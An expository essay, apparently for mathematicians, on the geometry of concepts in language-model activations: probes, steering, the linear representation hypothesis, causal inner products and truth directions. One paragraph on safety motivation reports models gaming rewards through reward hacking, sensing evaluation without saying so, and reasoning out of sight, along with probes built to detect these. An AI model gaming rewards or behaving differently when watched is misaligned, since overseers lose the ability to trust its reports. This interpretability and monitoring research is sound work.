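# The geometry of concepts inside neural networks as academic work for geometers and statisticians

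## Activation space and the basic terms

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps, called weights. The network computes many intermediate lists of numbers, and any list of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. The geometry of concepts is the study of where those points lie. For example, the points for French sentences may all lie to one side of the points for English sentences, and the points for the days of the week may lie around a circle. The study is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with explaining what networks compute, and most recent work in it concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

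This research mostly uses tools taught in mathematics or statistics departments: linear algebra, regression, convex sets, and the theory of curves and surfaces. Geometers and statisticians thinking of joining may want to know what researchers have proved or measured about the geometry, and what kind of career the work offers in a university or in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

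### From tokens to activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each input token, then passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Layers also move information between positions in the text, so the vector at the word "bank" ends up different in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

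Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as computing a single number from its input vector. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the running total. Together, the neurons in a layer add a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the text.

An activation is the running total at a given layer for a given input. The activations of one layer lie in a vector space called activation space, which has thousands of dimensions in a large model.

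### The last step of a language model

At the top of the stack the model has to turn a vector into a prediction about the next token. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the context embedding, which is the final-layer activation that the model computes from the text x so far. They write γ(y) for the unembedding vector, which belongs to the token y and stays the same in every context. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), or in full:

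P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

The dot product of the two vectors gives each token a score. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Together, these two steps are called softmax. The model draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model with two dimensions and three tokens shows the arithmetic. Suppose the context "The princess grew up and became the" has the context embedding (1, 1). The unembedding vector of "queen" is (2, 1), so its score is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3. The exponentials of the three tokens' scores are about 2.72, 20.09 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17, so "queen" has a probability of 20.09/23.17, or 87 percent. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a different context embedding, (1, −1).

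| Token | Unembedding vector | Score at (1, 1) | Probability | Score at (1, −1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, −1) | 1 | 0.117 | 3 | 0.867 |
| queen | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.867 | 1 | 0.117 |
| bread | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.016 | −1 | 0.016 |

The probabilities depend on the unembedding vectors only through their differences. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the denominators, and the logarithm of the ratio is λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Here that is (1, 1)·(0, 2) = 2, and e² ≈ 7.4 is the ratio of 0.867 to 0.117. Adding the same vector to every γ would change no probability. This is why so much of the literature works with differences such as "queen" minus "king", with little attention to where a single word lies.

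The formula holds only for the final layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Further layers transform a middle-layer activation before the unembedding vectors are applied. Theorems that start from softmax therefore do not automatically apply to the middle layers, where experiments have tended to find the clearest linear structure.

The norm of a vector is its length, ‖a‖ = √(a·a). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, "king" and "queen" both have norm √5 and their dot product is 3, so their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. For "king" and "bread" it is −2/√5, about −0.89. Doubling the length of a vector doubles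 its dot product with every other vector but does not change its cosine similarities.

### Probes and steering

Researchers use linear probes to detect concepts in activations. A linear probe is a function w·h + b, where h is the activation and the vector w and number b are fitted to examples with known answers. To test whether a layer represents the language of a text, a researcher collects activations from French and English sentences and fits w and b so that the function is positive for French and negative for English. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. In the toy model, w = (0, 1) and b = 0 would work for gender, since a positive second coordinate favours "queen" over "king".

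Lee and colleagues credit Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with an early and influential use of linear probes in 2017. They trained linear classifiers on a network's intermediate layers, separately from the network, to see how much a linear function could recover at each depth. A later experiment shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on how the labels are defined. In 2023, Neel Nanda and coauthors examined a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent. From the colour probes alone, one would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

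A successful linear probe shows that information is present and that a linear function can extract it, but not whether the network uses it. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present, since a curved decision boundary might succeed where a flat one fails.

Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a direction. While the model is running, the researcher adds a multiple of a vector v to an activation, so that h becomes h + αv, and the remaining layers process the result. In the toy model, adding (0, −2) to the context embedding (1, 1) produces (1, −1), which is the second case in the table. "King" and "queen" swap probabilities, and "bread" keeps its probability of 0.016. This is the ideal result, because only one property of the output changes. Steering a real model often changes other properties too.

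According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used steering in 2025 to inject "thoughts" into language models and tested whether the models could report them. The models detected the injection and described it at least some of the time.

### The word analogies of 2013 and the linear representation hypothesis

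The idea that meaning might lie along directions is older than today's language models. In the early 2010s researchers were assigning each word one fixed vector, called a word vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and coauthors found that they could answer analogy questions with simple arithmetic on these vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

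The analogy king − man + woman = queen would hold exactly if each word's vector listed its attributes, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. If the two attributes were "royal" and "female", then "man" would be (−1, −1), "woman" (−1, 1) and "king" (1, −1), so king − man + woman would equal (1, 1), the vector for "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) build a theory of word statistics on attributes of this kind in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They regard the analogies as the natural precursor of linear structure in large language models.

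The historical result was weaker than its fame suggests. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that the standard method excludes the three words of the question as possible answers. Without that rule, "man is to woman as king is to what?" would usually return "king". Across a standard set of analogies, the word nearest to the computed point was the third word of the question in 93 percent of cases and the second word in another 5 percent. For plurals, ignoring the arithmetic and answering with the nearest neighbour of the third word was still right 70 percent of the time. Moving in the opposite direction to the one the analogy required scored 45 percent.

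The differences between word vectors did carry information. In one of the spaces that Linzen tested, the full method scored about 60 percent over all categories, while the nearest-neighbour shortcut scored about 24 percent. But the effect was uneven, and it depended on the test. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known set of word vectors, GloVe, that scored 75 percent on one collection of analogies and under 30 percent on a larger one.

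The general idea survived the move to modern networks. The linear representation hypothesis, stated informally, is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. One direction would distinguish French from English, another female from male, and moving an activation along one of them would change the corresponding property. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and coauthors popularized the name. Lee and colleagues counted only five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, a few of them on different topics such as the mental number line, and 612 by December 2025.

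Evidence for linear representations covers a wide range of concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found linear representations of place and time in language models, and other work that found a direction separating true statements from false ones. But Park and colleagues note that "linear" can refer to parallel differences between words, to what a probe can read or to what a steering vector can change, and it takes a proof to connect the three. Some features, such as the days of the week, do not fit the linear pattern.

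### What draws statisticians, geometers and safety researchers

Much of this will be familiar to statisticians. Fitting a probe is a regression with thousands of coefficients, often on few labelled examples, and estimation theory addresses how precisely the data determine the direction. Identifiability, the question of whether even unlimited data could determine a quantity, is a harder problem. Park and colleagues show that one can apply any invertible linear map to the unembedding vectors and a compensating map to the context embeddings without changing any probability. Training therefore cannot single out one set of angles as the true one. Covariance, which measures how coordinates vary together, is used in looking for a principled way to choose. Other parts will be familiar to geometers. The context embeddings at which "queen" beats every other token form a convex region, because each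 rival token divides the space along a flat boundary; in the toy model the region is a wedge. Each choice of distance makes activation space a different metric space, and features that run along circles and spirals introduce curvature.

People who worry about AI safety have a more practical reason to study activations, because a model's words may not reveal what drives its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated reader to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text before its release. They found cases in which the activations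 indicated that the model was being evaluated, although its output did not mention this. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task, and probes that detect the signal in real time. Shone and Dunlap compared trained classifiers with individual neurons chosen without labelled data. The classifiers were usually better at spotting harmful text, but the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Lindsey also announces a change of emphasis that may matter to mathematicians as much as any of these results. Anthropic's team long aimed at a full account of how networks work, but it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

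## What it means for a concept to be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis does not specify what makes a direction represent a concept. Park and colleagues found that researchers used the name for three different claims. On the subspace view, a concept is the line along which matching pairs of words differ, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". On the measurement view, it is the direction a linear probe uses to predict the concept's value. On the intervention view, it is the vector that changes only that concept when added to an activation.

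A concept could be a direction in one of these senses but not another, since a probe can detect a concept along a direction that the network does not use. Park and colleagues gave definitions under which they proved that differences between words yield a probe and differences between contexts yield a steering vector.

### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values in a fixed order, such as male→female. The order gives the direction a sign, so female→male has the opposite vector. They define a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The definition assumes that the word alone determines the concept's value, so "king" always counts as male.

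Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, so that every combination of their values has a word. Male→female and English→French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not separable, because no output can be the French version and the Russian version at once.

### From word pairs to a probe

Write Y(0) and Y(1) for the two words of a counterfactual pair. Under Definition 2.1, a vector γ_W is an unembedding representation of the concept W if every pair satisfies

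γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ_W for some positive number α.

The differences may vary in length from pair to pair, but they must all point the same way.

Theorem 2.2 connects this to measurement. Suppose the next word is certain to be one of the two in the pair. The log-odds of the second word against the first are then

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)]
= λ(x)·γ(Y(1)) − λ(x)·γ(Y(0))
= λ(x)·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)))
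= α λ(x)·γ_W.

The first lines repeat the softmax calculation for "king" and "queen", and the last line applies Definition 2.1. The log-odds are therefore linear in the context embedding, and γ_W supplies the coefficients of the probe. Everything before the last line holds for any two words in any softmax model, such as "king" and "bread". Only the definition has empirical content, because it requires the same direction for all the pairs.

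A probe fitted to labelled texts can have a different direction from the unembedding representation. If the French texts in the sample were mostly about men, the probe could use signs of maleness as evidence of French. The unembedding representation is not affected by that correlation, and Park and colleagues suggest viewing it as an ideal probe.

### From pairs of contexts to a steering vector

Steering changes the context embedding, so it needs a definition in terms of contexts. Park and colleagues take pairs such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Their Definition 2.3 applies to pairs of context embeddings λ₀ and λ₁ for which W = 1 is more probable at λ₁ than at λ₀ and, for each concept Z that is causally separable from W, the probabilities of Z's values given the value of W are the same at both. The vector λ_W is an embedding representation of W if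 λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W for every such pair.

By Theorem 2.2, moving from λ₀ to λ₁ changes the log-odds of W by a positive multiple of (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_W and the log-odds of Z by a positive multiple of (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_Z. These conditions require the first change to be positive and the second to be zero, so λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0.

Theorem 2.5 follows in one more step. After a researcher adds cλ_W to the context embedding, the log-odds within a pair that differs only in Z are

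α(λ + cλ_W)·γ_Z = αλ·γ_Z + αc(λ_W·γ_Z) = αλ·γ_Z,

which does not depend on c. The same calculation with γ_W in place of γ_Z leaves a positive multiple of c, so the odds of the target concept rise steadily.

A toy model with four tokens shows that the steering vector can point in a different direction from the probe. "King" and "queen" keep their vectors from the earlier example. The feminine word minus the masculine one is (0, 2) in both languages, and the French word minus the English one is (1, 1) for both genders. A steering vector for gender must have a positive dot product with (0, 2) and a zero dot product with (1, 1). The vector (−2, 2) meets both conditions. The last column of the table shows the result of adding the probe direction (0, 2) instead.

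| Token | Unembedding vector | Probability at (−1, −1) | After adding (−2, 2) | After adding (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, −1) | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| queen | (2, 1) | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.440 |
| roi | (3, 0) | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| reine | (3, 2) | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.440 |

Adding either vector raises the probability of a feminine word from 12 to 88 percent. The first leaves the probability of a French word at 12 percent, while the second raises it to 50 percent. The causal inner product is chosen to make causally separable concepts perpendicular, and it can be used to convert the probe direction into the steering vector.

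### What steering can still disturb

Theorem 2.5 constrains only the odds within a pair, so probability can still move to words outside every pair. Suppose the toy model has a fifth token, "ruler", with the unembedding vector (1, 1). It starts with a probability of 22 percent. Adding (−2, 2) raises that to 94 percent and leaves "queen" with less than 5 percent, although the odds between "queen" and "king" have changed exactly as the theorem predicts.

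All three original authors later raised this objection to their own test. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) notes that differences between scores are not probabilities, and that the common practice of adding a probe vector to an activation mixes two types of object. When the team steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from plain verbs to third-person verbs in a sentence ending "to build and", simple addition shifted much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way.

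Their alternative, dual steering, starts from the average of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. It adds the probe vector to that average, then looks for a context embedding that would produce the new average. In the example, probability moved directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Park, Nief and colleagues prove that, among all context embeddings with the same probe reading, dual steering picks the one whose output distribution diverges least from the original, whenever a closest one exists. The guarantee about unrelated concepts also requires an accurate probe and a distribution that splits cleanly into the concept and everything else. When the model is nearly certain of a few words, the calculation fails unless the researcher adds a correction. Simple addition sometimes did well too, typically when the vector was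 the average difference between two sets of context embeddings.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the original definitions on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, on which GloVe did poorly. Four were translations between languages, and the last contrasted common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". The number of word pairs per concept ranged from 4 for pronoun→possessive to 63 for noun→plural, with 11 for male→female.

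The researchers first tested whether the differences within a concept share a direction. For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs and projected the pair's own difference onto that average, so that no pair helped define the direction it was tested against. As a baseline, they projected the differences between the words in 100,000 random pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs projected much further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", perhaps because the parts of different things have little in common.

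This is good evidence for a shared component, but Definition 2.1 requires more. A difference can project strongly onto the average and still have a large remainder in other directions, and random word pairs are an easy baseline to beat. The vocabulary also adds noise. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector and had to be left out. The French word "est" is also the first piece of "estuary" and "estrange", so the same vector is used for those words too.

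To test the measurement claim, the researchers computed the French→Spanish direction from 35 word pairs and applied it to 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia that they had not used to fit it. The dot products were mostly negative for French and positive for Spanish, as Theorem 2.2 predicts. The male→female direction did not separate the two languages.

To test the intervention claim, they wrote contexts with ChatGPT's help and kept 15 for which "king" was the model's top prediction. They then added multiples of the male→female steering vector. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. The table shows the five most probable tokens after "Long live the" at four steering strengths. An underscore marks a token that is not a word.

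| Rank | Strength 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | king | Queen | queen | queen |
| 2 | King | queen | Queen | Queen |
| 3 | Queen | king | _ | lady |
| 4 | queen | King | lady | woman |
| 5 | _ | _ | king | women |

One result in the table departs slightly from the theorem. "Queen" ranks above "queen" at strength 0.1 and below it at 0.2. Capitalization is causally separable from gender, so the odds between these two tokens should not have changed. The steering vector is an estimate, and it evidently moved capitalization too, though the ranks are not enough to determine by how much.

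Two other contexts gave weaker results. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" ranked first only at strength 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never ranked first. It came second to "woman", which fits the concept but is not the intended word.

### Word pairs that differ in several ways

The definitions depend on pairs that differ in only one concept, and such pairs are hard to find. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over many pairs helps, since other pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", differ in neither way. But it does not remove a difference that most pairs share. If the feminine words on a list were usually longer than the masculine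 ones, the average would include length as well as gender. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for steering vectors computed from contrasting prompts.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of inputs that differ in several unknown concepts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The method trains a small network to rebuild the difference between the two activations from as few directions as possible. The paper proves that, with enough data, this recovers the directions of the individual concepts, up to order and length.

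The proof requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first. With three concepts A, B and C, it is enough to have pairs that change A and B, pairs that change B and C, and pairs that change A and C, even though no concept ever changes alone. The proof does not apply if A and B always change together. For "king" and "queen", some pairs must change gender without changing the first letter, and others must change the first letter without changing gender.

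The theorem also requires at least as many dimensions as varying concepts, and a researcher still has to work out which direction belongs to which concept. More importantly, it assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts. It shows how to find directions if the hypothesis is true, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis.

### Truthfulness, a concept with no word pair

Some concepts have no counterfactual words. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" false. Nguyen and Leng therefore replace pairs of words with pairs of prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. They subtract one activation from the other in each pair, scale each difference to length one and add the results. The scaling prevents a single long difference from dominating. If two differences are (1, 0) and (0, 3), their plain average points along (1,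 3), while the sum of the scaled differences points along (1, 1). The direction of this sum is the maximum likelihood estimate of the true direction if the scaled differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around it, a counterpart of the normal distribution on a sphere.

TruthfulQA is a test with many tempting false answers. With only six example questions, the resulting direction identified the true answer 59.7, 56.2 and 71.1 percent of the time in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2. The models scored 31.0, 35.9 and 29.9 percent when they answered in the standard way, although a variant of that procedure raised the largest model's score to 59.2 percent. An older method of extracting the direction came within two points of the new one, so the gain came mostly from reading the activations rather than from the statistical refinement.

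It is less clear what such a direction measures. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions fitted to one set of statements carry over to others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines how much of this transfer the wording alone could explain. Classifiers given only short word sequences did no better than guessing on most datasets. When trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated Spanish translations, such a classifier scored 0.50, while the published probes on two LLaMA-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99. But when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier was wrong every time, and the probe on the smaller model was right only 7 percent of the time.

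How well a direction represents a concept also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 they classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. One direction worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

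*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but it performed close to chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did detect these cases, so there was a general direction that training on narrower data had missed.

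The general direction worked worse for steering. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. These effects are small, but they show that the claim that a direction measures a concept is distinct from the claim that intervening along it controls the same concept.

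Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a more deflationary account in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. A correct and an incorrect answer to the same question usually also differ in how probable the model finds them, just as "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter as well as in gender. In four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, they trained probes to detect correctness. Probes trained on pairs in which the correct answer was the more probable one chose answers better than a baseline that compared the answers' average log-probabilities. Probes trained on pairs in which the correct answer was the less probable one did worse than the baseline, although the labels were just as accurate.

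Probes trained only on wrong answers, sorted by the probability the model assigned them, still selected correct ones. A fixed vector built to steer Gemma-3-4B toward correct answers favoured whichever answer was initially more probable. The wording controls in *How High Is 0.6?* do not rule out the explanation that such directions track probability rather than truth, since a model's probabilities depend on much more than short word sequences. A convincing truth direction would have to work on questions where the model assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer.

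Even a direction that works at the start of a conversation may not work at the end. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B, using both ordinary questions and questions asked after the model had been told to give opposite answers. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness. The direction still sorted basic scientific facts correctly, but it reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", classifying the previously factual answer as non-factual. Steering along a direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. Theorem 2.2 rules out such a reversal for word pairs at the last layer, because unembedding vectors are the same in every context. No such fixed vectors constrain a probe fitted to middle-layer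 activations.

### Layers before the last

Most of the work on truthfulness concerns middle layers, where neither theorem applies. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on six behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, in which probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. They consider the reason an open problem.

They also propose a way to connect the three notions at any layer. If a concept has a direction v, and the probe reads it as h·v, then steering by αv changes the reading to h·v + α‖v‖². This is correct, but it holds for every vector v, including one that has no effect on the rest of the network. It shows that steering changes the probe's reading, but not whether the output changes as intended. In the four-token model above, adding the probe direction raised the gender reading but also made the output French half the time.

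Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why steering vectors and probes transform differently. If we describe the same activations in new coordinates that double the first one, the first coordinate of every steering vector must also double, while that of every probe must halve to keep its readings the same. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, but there is no general way to convert one into the other without choosing an inner product. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another.

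Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable version of the hypothesis must name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. It must also state whether the claim is that a linear function can recover the feature within a set error, or that the model uses the representation to produce its output. The strong version, that all features are directions, already has counterexamples. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, an older type, to repeat sequences. The smallest networks encoded the token at each position in a vector's size rather than its direction, though larger ones learned linear solutions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception.

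By the stricter standard, the evidence is a growing list of individual cases. The survey lists linear representations of political perspective in the middle layers of three 7-billion-parameter models, and of sentiment in several other models. It also lists failures. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives. Some later formulations don't require a concept to have an opposite, so they can cover a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but their proofs still apply only to the last layer.

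*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives another formulation, for models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. It redefines probing and steering in terms of physical quantities and how they change under a candidate sequence of actions. In OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained model of this kind, linear probes and linear steering were competitive with much more flexible nonlinear methods.

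## Which angles and distances in activation space carry meaning

The angle between two directions depends on the choice of inner product, and the ordinary dot product is only one option. Researchers often take a cosine similarity near zero as a sign that a model represents two concepts separately, and a high one as a sign that it represents them similarly. But in the four-token model, the directions for gender and language are 45 degrees apart, although the four words combine the two concepts freely. Another model with exactly the same outputs puts them at 90 degrees.

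### Training does not fix the angles

Park and colleagues start from a change of coordinates. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and every context embedding λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The score of token y becomes

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ(y) + β) = λ·γ(y) + (A⁻ᵀλ)·β.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for every version.

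To see the effect on angles, we first swap the two coordinates of every vector in the four-token model, which changes no dot product. Gender now lies along (1, 0) and English→French along (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) fixes (1, 0) and sends (1, 1) to (0, 1), so the two directions become orthogonal. The compensating map sends a context embedding (a, b) to (a, a + b).

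| Token | Old vector | New vector | Score at the old context, (−1, −1) | Score at the new context, (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) | −1 | −1 |
| queen | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | −3 | −3 |
| roi | (0, 3) | (−3, 3) | −3 | −3 |
| reine | (2, 3) | (−1, 3) | −5 | −5 |

The four tokens used to form a slanted parallelogram and now form a rectangle. Other choices of A can produce any angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

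The shift β alone can change the cosine similarity between two single words. In the original toy model, "king" was (2, −1) and "queen" was (2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding (−2, 0) to every token moves these two to (0, −1) and (0, 1), which changes their cosine similarity to −1 but leaves all probabilities the same.

Parallel differences stay parallel because the same matrix acts on all of them, so word pairs can still define a concept's direction. The dot product of a context embedding with the difference between two token vectors also stays the same, since it equals the two tokens' log-odds.

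In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured the effect in two small image classifiers by transforming the last hidden layer and adjusting the final weights to compensate. In a network for handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.13 on average, while every prediction stayed the same. In a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average change was 0.05. In both networks, an image kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. Cain chose these transformations, and training might never produce them, so the experiment doesn't estimate how much angles differ between networks produced by training.

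### An inner product for concepts that vary freely

Any inner product on a d-dimensional space has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = u·Mv, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. For the ordinary dot product, M is the identity. Since training does not determine M, Park and colleagues choose it so that orthogonality reflects how concepts relate. Under their Definition 3.1, an inner product is causal if ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. Gender and language must therefore be orthogonal, but English→French and English→Russian need not be, because they are not causally separable.

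A causal inner product also converts probes into steering vectors. By Theorem 3.2, if γ_W is the unembedding representation of a concept, then Mγ_W is its embedding representation. The proof checks the two conditions that a steering vector has to meet:

(Mγ_W)·γ_W = ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩ > 0,
(Mγ_W)·γ_Z = ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0.

In the toy model, measuring angles after applying A is the same as measuring them with the inner product defined by M = AᵀA, which has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by M gives (1, −1). Swapping the coordinates back gives (−1, 1), which has the same direction as (−2, 2), the steering vector that left the probability of a French word unchanged.

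The theorem also requires enough concepts to make the answer unique. For each concept W, there must be d − 1 others, all causally separable from W, whose directions together with γ_W form a basis. In LLaMA-2 that means 4,095 other concepts, far more than anyone has tested. The theorem is still very useful in practice, because pairs of words that differ in one concept are much easier to find than pairs of contexts that do. The male→female steering vector used on LLaMA-2 was computed from word pairs using the theorem.

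### Whitening the vocabulary

Park and colleagues use the vocabulary to find M because they consider it infeasible to estimate many concept directions and solve for an inner product that makes the separable ones orthogonal. That would take too many concepts, and each estimate is noisy. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More generally, they assume (Assumption 3.3) that for causally separable W and Z, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent when γ is the vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The proof needs only that they are uncorrelated. The token must be drawn from the vocabulary rather than from ordinary text, where the two concepts might be correlated.

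Theorem 3.4 derives M from this assumption. Suppose there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length one under M, and let these vectors be the columns of a matrix G. Then:

1. The columns are orthogonal and have length one under M, so GᵀMG = I and M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. By Theorem 3.2, the steering vectors are the columns of MG. Their readings across the vocabulary are uncorrelated, so GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
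3. Substituting the first result into the second gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity, M is Cov(γ)⁻¹, the matrix that defines the Mahalanobis distance. Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, which means multiplying each one by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) so that their covariance becomes the identity, and then taking ordinary dot products.

For the four tokens in the table, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Under the inner product this inverse defines, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are orthogonal, as they should be. After whitening, the tokens form a square with sides of length 2.

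The matrix A also made gender and language orthogonal, but it turned the same tokens into a rectangle with sides 2 and 1. Both inner products are causal, but they give different angles for directions that mix the two concepts. The difference "reine" minus "king" is at 27 degrees to the gender direction in the rectangle and at 45 degrees in the square. Orthogonality does not determine the length of each concept's axis. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and the orthogonality of d concepts gives d(d − 1)/2 equations, which leaves d numbers undetermined. In LLaMA-2 these are the 4,096 diagonal entries of D. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1.

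The angles after whitening also depend on the assumption about the vocabulary. Adding "ruler" to the toy vocabulary at (1, 1) changes the whitened angle between gender and language from 90 degrees to 58, although the four original words have not moved. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single word has little influence, but a large group of tokens unrelated to either concept could have the same effect.

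Whitening does solve the original problem. If γ becomes Aγ + β, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the matrices cancel:

(Au)·(A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v.

Whitened angles are therefore the same in every coordinate system that gives the same probabilities. Weighting common words more heavily than rare ones in the covariance would produce different angles that also have this property.

### The angles between 27 concepts

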